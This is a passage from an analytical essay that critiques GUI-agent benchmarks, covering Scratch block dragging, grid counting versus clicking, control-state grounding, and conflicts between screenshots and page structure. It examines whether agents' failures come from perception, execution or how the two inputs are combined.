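With the starting point, GPT-5's success within three tries rose from 11 of 30 tasks to 22 in drags for filling slots and mouths, but fell from 10 of 30 to 6 in drags for stacking. The drop is small enough to be chance, but the starting point evidently didn't help with stacking.

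Geometry may explain some of this. A block keeps its position relative to the pointer while it moves, so the release point depends on where the agent picked the block up:

release point = pick-up point + (position of the target's joint − position of the block's own joint)

An empty slot is a visible shape that the model can aim at. When an agent stacks blocks, however, the release point may be on blank canvas, and the model has to calculate it from three other positions, even if it is told where to pick up the block. Stacking is easier for a person because Scratch shows a grey outline of where the block will attach before they let go. The agents in this study don't see that outline, because they give both ends of the drag in one command and see the screen again only when the drag is over.

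### What the hints added

The written hints explain how to place blocks. To add a block at the bottom of a stack, for instance, the model should align it with the target's left edge and release it 15 to 20 pixels below the bottom edge. To add a block at the top, the model must raise it by its own height. To insert a value, the model should aim at the centre of the slot.

With these hints, GPT-5 solved 31 of the 60 tasks within three tries, up from 21 without them. The hints didn't improve its view of the screen or its control of the mouse, so the gain suggests that it had lacked knowledge of how blocks snap together. The effect is modest, since the published accuracies imply that GPT-5's successful attempts rose from 39 to 50 out of 180. For UI-TARS, the same calculation gives a rise from 5 to 30, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

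Two other results suggest that these are not random slips. If GPT-5's attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success each time, three tries would have solved about 52 percent of the tasks. They solved 35 percent, so GPT-5 tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Its bad drops also missed the valid area by 36 pixels on average, nearly the height of a simple block. Errors like these could come from a mistaken idea of where the block belongs or from making the same arithmetic error every time.

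The researchers describe what they measured as visuomotor control. The term fits a child using a mouse better than these agents, because the software moves the pointer to exactly the pixel the model specifies. A missed drop therefore always means that the model specified the wrong pixel. It may have misjudged where an edge lies, not known the snapping rule, or miscalculated the release point. Since grounding usually counts as part of acting, misjudging the edge and miscalculating the point are both execution failures. Not knowing the rule is a different kind of failure, because more accurate aim wouldn't fix it.

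### Two hundred questions about screenshots

The perception quiz has 200 questions about whether blocks are connected, whether partly hidden blocks exist, and what values fields contain. The connection and existence questions have yes-or-no answers, as do some field questions ("Is the field set to 'space'?"). The other field questions require the exact value.

| Model | Connection | Existence | Field | Overall |
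|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 93.8% | 98.4% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 78.8% | 88.4% | 77.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 61.7% | 63.7% | 78.4% | 67.5% |

The percentages are consistent with a quiz of 60 connection, 80 existence and 60 field questions. Qwen3-VL's connection score in the table follows from that split and the model's overall score.

Zhang and colleagues compare GPT-5's 90.5 percent on this quiz with its 23.33 percent on single drags. They reason that since the model can see the blocks and how they relate, its main limitation must be turning a correctly perceived screen into precise actions. They also say that their tests rule out perception deficits, and that progress will depend less on planning than on precise dragging that takes snapping into account.

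The two percentages are not on the same scale, however. At least 140 of the 200 questions have only two possible answers, so guessing earns many points on the quiz and almost none on the drags. The questions and drags also use different screens and targets, so they aren't matched items that differ only in the required output. Even a model that was equally good at both would show a large gap between the scores, which here is 67 points.

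GPT-5 also did worse on the connection questions than its overall score suggests, getting 13 of 60 wrong. If the answers were evenly balanced between yes and no, correcting for guessing would reduce its 78.3 percent to about 57. These questions matter most for building programs, because after every drop the agent must decide from the new screenshot whether the block has attached. If it mistakes a near miss for a connection, it will keep building and produce a program that doesn't run. The failure would come from a bad drop followed by a misreading, and a correct reading could have saved the run.

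The researchers based the quiz questions on mistakes that kept appearing in failed runs, where models saw connections that weren't there, overlooked partly hidden blocks and misread fields. So misreadings did happen during the interactive tasks, but the study doesn't count how often they occurred or how many runs failed because of them. Those counts would be far better evidence about the cause of failure than a separate quiz.

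### The question the quiz leaves out

None of the question types covers where a block would snap, though the models did worst at judging this in the single-drag tests. The snap position is at least partly a fact about the screen, since it depends on where the edges of the blocks lie, how tall the blocks are and which slots are free. An agent can know that two blocks are unconnected, and be right about every field, but still be unable to judge where one must go to join the other.

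The quiz could have covered this without asking for coordinates. An evaluator could mark four points on a screenshot, say where the agent is holding the block, and ask at which point it should let go. A model that chose the right point but gave the wrong coordinates in the drag task would have trouble producing coordinates. A model that chose the wrong point would need to see the blocks better or learn the snapping rule, and repeating the question with the rule supplied would help show which. As it stands, models do well on the quiz but badly on the drag test, which depends on a fact the quiz doesn't cover.

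Comparing models doesn't support the argument either. Qwen3-VL scored 13 points below GPT-5 on the quiz but did about as well on single drags. This could mean that reading ability doesn't limit dragging, or equally that the quiz measures the wrong kind of reading, and three models are too few to tell which.

GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL were level on single drags, but in primitive mode GPT-5 completed 11 full tasks and Qwen3-VL completed two. Something other than single-drag accuracy must explain this gap, so dragging probably doesn't account for nearly everything. The cause could be planning, which the study can't rule out because it has no composite result for Qwen3-VL. It could also be reading, including the ability to notice that a drop has failed.

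### How misreadings add up over a task

A high quiz score still leaves room for misreadings in a long task. Suppose that each change to a block depends on one reading, that GPT-5 gets 90.5 percent of readings right, and that its errors are independent. The average task changes 9.14 blocks, so the chance of getting through it without a misreading is

0.905^9.14 ≈ 0.40

On these assumptions, only about 40 percent of tasks would be free of misreadings.

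Treating errors as independent is a rough assumption, because they cluster on crowded canvases and leave more of the other tasks error-free. Differences in task length have a similar effect. If half the tasks needed one change and the other half 17, the average would still be about nine, but 54 percent of tasks would be free of misreadings. The quiz questions are also probably harder than most of the readings an agent makes, because the researchers built the quiz around known mistakes.

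The share of tasks without a misreading could also be lower. A single change may require several readings, because the agent has to find the block, find the target and check the result. If the only reading that matters is whether the block has connected, GPT-5's relevant score is 78.3 percent, and the share falls to about 11 percent. However, some misreadings do no harm, and agents can correct others when they look again.

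A quiz score of 90.5 percent is therefore too low to rule out perception as a cause of the failures, though the calculation doesn't show that perception caused them. The same rough figures suggest that misreading was not the only cause. GPT-5 built the right program in 62.65 percent of tasks when it needed neither to see nor to drag. If it also had a 40 percent chance of reading everything correctly, and any misreading made the task fail, it should have completed about 25 percent of tasks with the mouse, but it completed 13 percent.

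A similar calculation shows that dragging alone could also account for many of the failures. If every change needed a drag, and each attempt succeeded 23.33 percent of the time, an agent that always noticed its failures and tried again would need about 39 drags for an average task, leaving 11 of its 50 steps for everything else. The study gives no way to tell how many failures each of the two explanations accounts for.

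Some of the findings hold up well. Single drags often fail on a test that checks for an actual connection. Even allowing for the small number of tasks, GPT-5's true success rate on the first try is unlikely to be above about 35 percent. The quiz also rules out gross misreading by GPT-5, which read 59 of 60 fields correctly and usually spotted half-hidden blocks. It rules out much less for UI-TARS, whose score on connections was close to chance.

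### Newer models and other kinds of drag

As of December 2026, there seems to be no reply to the study and no rerun of its tasks with models from the second half of the year. *ScratchWorld* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark with a similar title, can be confused with the study. It also uses Scratch, but it tests whether models can predict what a program will do next, not whether agents can build one with a mouse.

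The published scores therefore describe models from 2025, and newer ones are much better at operating software in general. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* for August 2026 lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent on ordinary desktop tasks, without an accessibility tree. That score is only weak evidence that the model can handle Scratch, because most of those tasks don't involve dragging. Bout, Langevin and Riochet (2026) found in *DragOn* that 50 of the 361 tasks in OSWorld, the benchmark behind the leaderboard, need at least one drag. If the leaderboard uses the same tasks, an agent that failed all 50 and completed the rest would score 86.1 percent.

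Bout and colleagues also tested drags directly, by asking models for the start and end points needed to highlight text, select spreadsheet cells, resize objects and move sliders. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models they tested all scored below 30 percent. These scores may understate the models' ability, because the benchmark accepts only one small target area even where other end points would work. For example, when someone widens a picture by dragging its side handle, moving the pointer up or down makes no difference, but the benchmark can mark such an answer wrong. The Scratch study avoided this problem by trying the drops in the real program.

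Models have become far better at locating things that have a name or a visible outline. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* reports 97.5 percent on ScreenSpot-V2, where the model must point to an element from a description, and 76.6 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses professional software with small targets. Small errors also matter less with a button, since any point inside it works. The place where a block should be released has no label and often no outline, so these scores may not predict how well models can locate it.

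Drawing geometric figures is an even stricter test, because the agent has to hit a point on an empty canvas. *PAGER* (Wei, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave models construction problems that took an average of about 46 actions each in the geometry program GeoGebra. It tested several newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. General models could choose the right type of action more than 88 percent of the time and still complete fewer than 6 percent of the problems.

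Wei and colleagues call this a gap between understanding and execution, much as the Scratch researchers do. But the agents in Wei and colleagues' study have only three types of action (clicking, drawing on the canvas and typing), and clicks make up 48 percent of the recorded actions. A model can know that the next step is to draw something without having read the figure correctly or worked out where the next point belongs.

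Training on examples helps in both settings. Wei and colleagues trained a small open model that completed about four times as many constructions as the best general model, and Bout and colleagues trained one that beat all the leading models on their drag tasks. These results may be enough for a developer who only wants an agent that can drag. They are less useful for diagnosis, because examples with exact coordinates can teach a model to see edges more accurately, to know where things attach and to produce better positions at the same time.

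## Asking for an answer and an action on the same image

The Scratch study can't show whether a model that missed a given drag had read that screen correctly. Evaluators can check this with matched items, which pair a question with an action task on the same image and target. If a model answers the question correctly but gets the action wrong, the evaluator has reason to look for a cause other than misreading.

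*ROSE* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to grids of small pictures. Nearly every cell in a grid contains the same picture, but a few contain a slightly different one. The model must count the cells that differ or "click" them by writing their row and column numbers.

### One grid, five tasks

O is the set of odd cells in a grid. The instructions never describe the odd picture, so the model has to work out from the grid what most cells look like and which ones differ. Most tasks also specify a region R, and the target is then O ∩ R, the odd cells inside the region.

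Take a grid with four rows and five columns, where x marks an odd cell:

```
      C1  C2  C3  C4  C5
R1    o   x   o   o   o
R2    o   o   o   o   o
R3    o   o   o   x   o
R4    x   o   o   o   o
```

O contains three cells: row 1 column 2, row 3 column 4, and row 4 column 1. The five types of task could then look like this:

| Task | Region R | Odd cells in R | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
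| Global counting | Whole grid | 3 | `COUNT(3)` |
| Local counting | Rows 3 to 4 | 2 | `COUNT(2)` |
| Local clicking | Rows 3 to 4 | 2 | `CLICK(R3,C4); CLICK(R4,C1); DONE` |
| Visual-region clicking | A box drawn around rows 1 to 2, columns 3 to 5 | 0 | `DONE` |
| Exclusion clicking | Everything except column 4 | 2 | `CLICK(R1,C2); CLICK(R4,C1); SUBMIT(2)` |

In visual-region clicking, an outline or a mask on the image marks the region, so the model has to read its borders from the picture. The other regional tasks give the borders as row and column numbers. Some regions contain no odd cells, some a few and some all of them, so a model can't do well by always clicking every odd cell it finds.

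A click answer passes only if it lists every correct cell and no others, in any order. Any text besides the formal answer also makes it fail.

### The drop from counting to clicking

The benchmark has 1,512 grids with five items each, or 7,560 items in all. The pictures include easily confused Chinese characters, emoji and pixel art. Wang and colleagues tested nine models on 5,560 of the items and sent each item separately, so a model clicking cells couldn't refer back to its own count.

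One trained person scored 98.8 percent, which shows that the differences are visible and the tasks are solvable. But the comparison with models is not quite even, because the person could zoom in and clicked the cells directly in a web page instead of writing out coordinates.

Most models did much worse at clicking than at counting:

| Model | Average on two counting tasks | Average on three clicking tasks | Drop in points |
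|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4% | 90.1% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.4% | 70.0% | 23.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 72.8% | 35.3% | 37.5 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 60.5% | 16.0% | 44.5 |

Some of this drop is unsurprising, because a model needs only one number to report three odd cells but six to click them, an x and a y coordinate for each. A model that misses one odd cell and mistakes an ordinary cell for an odd one will also get the count right and the clicks wrong.

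Difficulty reading the grids can't explain much of the drop. When Wang and colleagues kept only the grids on which a model's global count was correct, Qwen3.6-Plus's clicking average rose only from 35.3 to 38.0 percent, and GLM-5V-Turbo's from 16.0 to 17.8 percent. They then ran further controls to find the cause.

### Clicking without a region

The first control removes the region. Three models saw the same grids as in global counting, but had to click every odd cell. The table compares these results with those for the two main kinds of region:

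| Model | Counting, whole grid | Clicking, whole grid | Clicking, region in numbers | Clicking, highlighted region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.8% | 91.8% | 93.6% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.8% | 86.5% | 75.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.3% | 67.1% | 39.5% | 37.7% |

Qwen3.6-Plus lost 13.2 points when it had to give coordinates instead of a count, and another 29.4 when it had to restrict its clicks to a highlighted region. The other two models also lost more at the second step. Wang and colleagues conclude that producing coordinates explains only part of the gap, and that keeping clicks within the region is the larger difficulty.

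That holds for Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro even when the instructions give the region in numbers. It doesn't hold for GPT-5.5, which did slightly better with the region given in numbers than on the whole grid. GPT-5.5 did worse only when it had to see where the region was, which is at least partly a perception task. The highlighted version also adds an outline or mask to the plain grid, so this last comparison doesn't use exactly the same image.

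Qwen3.6-Plus often seems to ignore the region. When the region covered between half and three quarters of the grid, it gave the answer for the whole grid 59.3 percent of the time. Its click accuracy fell from 42.8 percent on the smallest grids to 22.7 percent on the largest, while its counting accuracy hardly changed. Row and column numbers are probably harder to work out when there are more cells.

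The whole-grid clicks also show that a model can get the count right while misreading some cells. When Qwen3.6-Plus clicked the right number of cells, at least one of them was wrong in 22 percent of cases.

A model can also give the wrong count for a grid that it reads correctly. Qwen3.6-Plus counted 80.3 percent of the grids correctly and clicked the right cells on 73.1 percent of those, or about 58.7 percent of all grids. But it clicked the right cells on 67.1 percent of all grids. The other 8.4 points must come from the 19.7 percent that it miscounted, so it clicked exactly the right cells on roughly four in ten of those. This is approximate because the figures are averages over five kinds of picture. Counting evidently introduces errors of its own, perhaps because listing the cells one by one helps a model keep track of them.

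### Exactly matched regions

The main benchmark has another weakness, which is that local counting and local clicking use different regions of the same grid. For the second control, Wang and colleagues took all 1,112 local clicking items in the test set and wrote a counting question about the same region of each grid. These are matched items in the strict sense. They make it possible to calculate how often a model acts correctly after a correct reading:

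conditional accuracy = items with both the count and the clicks right / items with the count right

The researchers report this for two models:

| Odd cells in the region | Qwen3.6-Plus: count right | Qwen3.6-Plus: clicks right if count right | GPT-5.5: count right | GPT-5.5: clicks right if count right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 18.3% | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| Some | 55.8% | 67.7% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
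| All | 84.7% | 78.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Overall | 63.2% | 52.7% | 96.7% | 95.8% |

Qwen3.6-Plus correctly counted the odd cells in about 63 of every 100 regions, but it clicked the right cells in only 33 of those 63. It did worst when the right action was to click nothing. After correctly answering that a region had no odd cells, it refrained from clicking only 18.3 percent of the time. In one published example of this failure, it clicked three odd cells elsewhere in the grid.

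The prompt may encourage this. It says to "click all cells" that differ and gives two example answers, each with two clicks. Neither example shows `DONE` on its own, so the prompt could reasonably be read as requiring at least one click. Adding an example with an empty answer would be an easy way to test this.

This also matters for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed 86.0 percent of the clicking items that had a target but only 32.9 percent of those that had none. On the items with a target alone, its clicking score is about 7 points below its counting average instead of 23. The comparison is rough, because the counting average still includes empty regions, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from Gemini clicking when there is no target.

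Agents on real interfaces also click when they shouldn't. The phone test by Wu and colleagues pairs each screenshot of a switch with two opposite instructions. If notifications are already on, the agent should click when told to turn them off and do nothing when told to turn them on. OS-Atlas-7B, a small model trained to operate interfaces, left the switch alone in only 35.8 percent of the cases that required no click.

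The test doesn't ask separately what state the switch is in, so these errors could come from misreading it. But at least one model, UI-TARS-7B, could apparently read many of the switches it pressed by mistake. It got 40 percent of the no-click cases right with its usual prompt, and 71 percent when Wu and colleagues had it identify the current state, work out the desired state and compare the two. It also began to skip some needed clicks, but its choices about whether to click improved from 67 to 81 percent overall.

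### Malformed answers

A model may also identify the right cells but write them in the wrong format. Wang and colleagues therefore report how many answers followed the required notation, whether or not they were correct. More than 99 percent of answers from Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5V-Turbo did, so their low clicking scores come from wrong answers rather than formatting errors.

The Claude models instead had trouble with the answer format. Only 61.3 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 62.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's were valid. More than half of their failed click answers were malformed, repeated a cell, named a cell outside the grid or gave a total that didn't match the clicks. Because the researchers checked for these faults first, an answer that was malformed and also named the wrong cells counts only as a format failure.

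Opus 4.8's overall score of 24.3 percent is therefore hard to interpret. It is about right as a measure of what the model could do if all the malformed answers had the wrong content, but the score would have been about 62 percent if they all had the right content. The parser's ban on extra text adds to this uncertainty, since a model that wrote a sentence of working before a correct answer would score zero.

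Format failures can distort a perception score as easily as an action score, because a malformed count looks like a misreading. They also affect the gap between the two scores when one answer is harder to write than the other, as a list of coordinates is harder to write than a single number. An agent that sends a malformed command does fail in practice, but the fix is a better prompt or a more tolerant parser. ROSE uses its own notation, so these format-failure rates are poor evidence of how often the same models would send an invalid click through their developers' computer-use tools.

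### Limits of the design

Conditioning on a correct count improves on comparing the average score on a quiz with the average score on a set of tasks, because it removes most of the cases in which the model couldn't make out the picture at all. But as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a correct count doesn't establish that the model had located every odd cell. The weakness is greatest for empty regions, where a model that overlooked every odd cell in the grid would also answer zero.

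A stricter version would keep only the grids on which a model had already clicked every odd cell correctly, then ask it to click only the odd cells in a given region. A failure on this second task would be hard to attribute to trouble seeing or locating the cells.

A model that clicks all three odd cells when the instruction covers only two has chosen the wrong step, so the error wouldn't count as an execution failure. ROSE is better evidence about the stage between reading and execution, where a model works out what the current task requires.

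In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest a more specific explanation for failures at this stage. They kept the scene, question and answer the same and changed only the visual aids, such as numbers that identify parts of the image. Aids suited to the task raised accuracy by up to 25 percent, while unsuitable ones had little effect or lowered it. The researchers conclude that models often see the relevant things but fail to connect the words in a question to the right places. Someone could test this explanation on ROSE by printing a label in every cell.

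Wang and colleagues also switched off explicit reasoning where a model allowed it. Filtering by region is easy to do in steps, by listing the odd cells and then crossing out those outside the region. Agents often reason before they act, and the gap might be smaller if these models could do the same.

The conditions weren't equal either. According to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, reasoning can't be turned off for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini had an advantage over any model that had to answer at once. But Wang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero for every model. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends 1.0 and warns that lower settings can degrade performance. We can't tell whether reasoning or temperature had the larger effect on Gemini's score.

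And nothing in ROSE is interactive. A click never changes the grid, so a model can neither correct a mistake nor make it worse.

### Whether the gap will last

Asking for coordinates doesn't always produce a large gap. GPT-5.5's scores fell by 5.3 points between counting and clicking, compared with about 2.5 for the person. On the matched regions, it clicked correctly after 95.8 percent of its correct counts. For this model and these grids, a correct answer is good evidence of a correct action.

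The gap does not necessarily close as models improve. The drop from counting to clicking shrank from 44 points in Qwen3-VL-Plus to 37.5 in Qwen3.6-Plus, but it grew from 42 points in GLM-4.6V to 44.5 in GLM-5V-Turbo, because counting improved more than clicking did. GPT-5.5 scores close to the maximum on both kinds of task, which leaves little room for a difference. A gap could reappear on harder images or with more complicated instructions.

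The gap varies so much between vision-language models that a figure from Qwen3.6-Plus would be badly wrong for GPT-5.5. An evaluator who wants to infer execution failure from correct answers therefore has to measure the link between answers and actions for the model being tested.

### The same question with real controls

With real controls, unlike with a grid, an agent can find the right control and still touch the wrong part of it. *FineState-Bench* measures this on screenshots from phones, websites and desktop programs, with 23 types of control such as sliders, switches and tabs. Each item has two instructions, one to point to the control and one to point to where an action would put it into the target state.

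The benchmark's creators drew one box around the whole control and a smaller one around the part that changes its state. They drew both boxes again for the layout after the change, since a control may move or grow. This gives four success measures:

| Measure | What counts as success | UGround-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR@Loc | The first point is inside the control | 53.0% | 36.4% |
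| SR@Int | The second point is inside the part that changes the state | 22.8% | 10.0% |
| ES-SR@Loc | The first point is inside the control's box for the target layout, and the state is exactly right | 36.6% | 13.9% |
| ES-SR@Int | The second point is inside the working part's box for the target layout, and the state is exactly right | 22.8% | 10.0% |

UGround-7B, a small model trained to locate interface elements, did best of the eight models in the main comparison, all from 2024 or 2025. It found the control in about half the items and the part to act on in fewer than a quarter. The gap varied widely by type of control. The model located 82.1 percent of sliders but never found the right point to set one. On steppers, the plus and minus buttons beside a number, it scored 96.7 percent for the control and 80.0 percent for the button. A stepper's button is visible, but a model has to work out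 the right point on a slider from the scale, much as it has to work out the release point for a Scratch block.

The measures for reaching the exact state add less than they appear to. In the main comparison, SR@Int and ES-SR@Int are identical for six of the eight models. The researchers take this to mean that a model that hits the working part usually reaches the right state. But the screenshots are static, so clicks change nothing, and the resulting state comes from a record or an annotation. The close match may therefore come from how the benchmark computes the scores.

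Some of the results for individual controls also look wrong. All eight models in the detailed results scored zero on dropdown lists, date pickers, time pickers, colour pickers, star ratings, segmented buttons and carousels, even for finding the control. The researchers describe the zeros on selecting dates, colours and similar values as a persistent weakness. But a model that can find 96.7 percent of steppers would probably find at least one dropdown list, so an error in the annotations or the scoring seems more likely.

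Scores based on boxes can also be too harsh. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) checked what rejected clicks would have done on ScreenSpot-V2. For the strongest models it examined, 20.6 percent of the rejected clicks would have had the correct result, for instance because they landed on a second button with the same function. The working part of a control is particularly hard to mark. When two people annotated the same items in *FineState-Bench*, their boxes had a median overlap of 68 percent for the working part and 83.5 percent for the whole control.

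The researchers also describe a perception stage, in which the model identifies the control and the intended state without pointing, but the four published scores don't include it. An experiment with hints gives some indirect evidence of what a model could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash first described the target and drew a box around the part to act on, then attempted the original task with its own description and box as hints. Its success at reaching the exact state rose from 17.6 to 29.8 percent on phones and from 0.7 to 15.4 percent on desktop programs, while the description alone made almost no difference.

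All the help came from the same model's output on the same screenshot, so the model could locate some targets that it missed when asked directly for a point. Part of the gain may come from the wording of the box request, which specified the part of the control that responds to input, while the ordinary prompt mentioned only the control. Either way, failing the original task didn't prove that the model couldn't see where to act.

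## Changing the image or the text description alone

An agent that receives a text description of the page along with the screenshot can learn what a field contains without looking at the image. *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with interface disturbances, runs WebVoyager this way, with an annotated screenshot and text about the elements on the page. A perception test that uses only the screenshot can't show whether such an agent relies on what it reads in the screenshot when it also has the text.

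In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (July 2026), Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the Scratch researchers, asked a model the same question several times, changing only the image or only the text description. If the answer changed, they knew which input caused it.

### Four versions of one question

In one item, a highlighted control on a web page reads "Reservations". The model has to choose between that and "Budget Truck", another phrase from the page. The right answer is always what a person would see on the screen. The main comparisons use four versions of each question:

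| Version | Screenshot | Structure | What the answer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | "Reservations" | Withheld | Whether the model can read the control |
| Structure only | Withheld | Shown | Whether it can find the value in the structure |
| Both agree | "Reservations" | "Reservations" | Whether it can answer with normal inputs |
| Both conflict | "Reservations" | "Budget Truck" | Which input it follows |

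When the screenshot and the text description agree, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model perceived the screenshot. GPT-5.4 answered 99 percent of the web questions correctly when given an accurate text description and no screenshot.

The researchers also tested the reverse conflict by changing the text in the picture while the structure kept the old value. GPT-5.4 reported the new text only 35 percent of the time, and InternVL3-8B, a small open model, 13 percent. Redrawing the original text in the same place left almost every answer correct, so the editing itself didn't cause these low rates.

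The full set has 735 items. The main results come from 120 questions about text on web pages. Another 110 are about icons, switches and labels on phones and desktops, and 30 test whether models recognise ordinary phone controls. The remaining 475 come from phone screens and live websites where the picture and structure may disagree even though neither was edited.

Two annotators who saw only the screenshots checked the labels, with models doing some of this annotation. The annotators agreed on 88 percent of the items, and each confirmed 94 percent of the web-text labels. The labels were least reliable for desktop icons, and this affected the results. GPT-5.4 followed the structure on 32 percent of all 60 desktop items, but on only 13 percent of the 46 whose labels both annotators confirmed.

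### The Perception-Fusion Gap

The study's main measure is the Perception-Fusion Gap, where "fusion" means combining the two inputs:

gap = items read correctly from the image alone but answered from the structure in a conflict / items read correctly from the image alone

Suppose a model reads 90 of 100 screenshots correctly when given only the image. When it also receives a text description that conflicts with the image, it gives the description's value for 45 of those 90. The gap is 45/90, or 50 percent. The ten screenshots it misread don't count, whatever it answers once it has the description.

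On web text, every model had a substantial gap:

| Model | Correct from the image alone | Gap | Gap, using a tight crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 51% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 69% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 90% | 57% | not tested |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 45% | 44% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 71% | 77% |

The last column shows the gap under a stricter check, because a model might answer correctly from the rest of the page without making out the control itself. The researchers showed the open models a tight crop of the control with no structure, then recalculated the gap using only the items the models read correctly from the crop.

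The crops also help estimate how much lucky guessing could matter. With two options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would score 86 percent if it read 72 of 100 items and guessed the other 28, getting half of them right. If the structure later determined its answers on all 14 lucky guesses, the model would have abandoned only about 16 percent of its real readings, not 30. But it scored 93 percent on the crops, which allows for only about seven lucky guesses. The same calculation then gives about 29 percent, so guessing can't explain most of the gap.

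### People and prompts

Two people saw the screenshots and structure for 120 of the items. They gave the on-screen value 94 to 95 percent of the time and followed the conflicting structure 3 percent. This suggests the questions aren't inherently ambiguous.

The comparison may not be quite even, however. The annotators were asked to pick the on-screen value and could answer "cannot tell". The models had to choose an option and were not told which input to trust. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was authoritative, its gap fell from 51 to 5 percent, close to the human figure.

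Even the order of the inputs affected the results. GPT-5.4 followed the structure in 55 percent of the web-text conflicts with the standard prompt, but in only 24 percent when the image came first. The gap therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so an evaluator who wants to explain an agent's failures has to measure it with the agent's own prompt.

### Whether the model discards a clear reading

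Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models process the image correctly and then override it. To test what determines the answers, they blanked out the conflicting value inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B's representation of the structure. In 63 percent of the cases where the model had followed the structure, its answer returned to the on-screen value. Blanking out the same number of random pieces of the structure had this effect in only 3 percent. The wrong answers therefore depend largely on the conflicting value in the text.

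This shows where the wrong answer comes from, but not whether the model also read the right one from the image. As evidence that it did, the paper reports that the image had a measurable influence inside the model even when the answer followed the structure. This evidence is weak, because an image can influence the model without being read correctly.

A different kind of conflict, between a picture and general knowledge, provides stronger evidence. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Some models answered "yellow", but simple classifiers could recover the colour shown from the models' early layers about equally well whether the final answer was right or wrong. A model can evidently hold visual information that doesn't reach its answer.

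Even so, "override" may be the wrong description, because a correct reading can be an uncertain one. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, propose that models add up the evidence from both inputs:

preference = (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence) + prior preference

The preference is the logarithm of the odds that the model chooses the text's answer over the image's. Evidence for the image's answer counts as negative. The researchers measured each input's evidence by showing the model that input alone, and varied the strength of the evidence by blurring images and scrambling words. They estimated the two weights from cases where at most one input was damaged. In a wider test that included cases with both inputs damaged, the formula explained 80 to 86 percent of the variation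 in three models' preferences and 69 percent in a fourth model's.

For example, suppose that on the "Reservations" item the model favours "Reservations" by 4 to 1 from the screenshot alone and "Budget Truck" by 20 to 1 from the structure alone. With equal weights and no prior preference, the combined odds are 20/4, or 5 to 1 for "Budget Truck". This model passes the image-only check and adds to the Perception-Fusion Gap, although it has no bias towards text. It would answer correctly if it read the screenshot with more certainty.

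Part of what the researchers call a fusion failure could therefore be a weakness of perception that does not show up in a right-or-wrong score. One of their results fits this account. When they blurred the control beyond recognition, Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated a wrong value from the structure 84 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent when it was clear. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator would need to record how strongly the model favoured each answer, as well as which one it gave.

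### Pages that nobody edited

An artificial conflict might be unlike anything an agent meets in practice, so the researchers searched 38 live websites for elements whose structure and visible text disagreed. They found 225. The results below cover the 182 for which both annotators confirmed the on-screen value.

In 140 of these, the structure held a description that differed from the visible label. The models nearly always reported the visible text and followed the structure at most 8 percent of the time. The other 42 came from tickers, clocks and counters, and their structure held an outdated value of the same field. The models followed the structure much more often in these cases, from 38 percent of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 88 percent for InternVL3-8B.

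The researchers produced the outdated values by saving the structure, waiting, and then taking the screenshot. An agent can have the same problem if a page changes between the two captures. But the human baseline didn't include these pages, and nothing in the study's description suggests that the models knew which input was newer. Without that information, choosing the structure is less clearly a mistake than on a static page.

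The phone screens contain a different mismatch, in which the structure lists elements that are no longer visible. Two people confirmed 114 such cases. Given both inputs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported 99 percent of the missing elements as visible, and InternVL3-8B reported 94 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors may reflect poor perception, since it identified missing elements from the screenshot alone only 45 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. InternVL3-8B did so 77 percent of the time, so its result is better evidence that the structure overrode a correct reading of the screenshot.

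The text description of a screen is also often incomplete. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined the screen collections that developers use to train agents. In the newer collection, about 43 percent of the elements that seemed to need a description had none, though some may have been decorative. An empty description can't contradict the screenshot, so these elements test whether an agent can manage without the text. *Tactile* (2026), a system that lets agents work through accessibility data, still falls back on vision because real applications often supply incomplete, outdated or misleading accessibility trees.

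The study measures how often models follow the structure in a conflict, but not how often an agent meets a conflict during its work, so it doesn't show how many failed tasks begin with one. Suppose an agent needs one fact from each of 30 screens, the structure is outdated for 2 percent of those facts, and the model follows the outdated structure in half of those cases. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 percent. At a conflict rate of 0.2 percent, it would be about 3 percent.

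### How the agent has to reply

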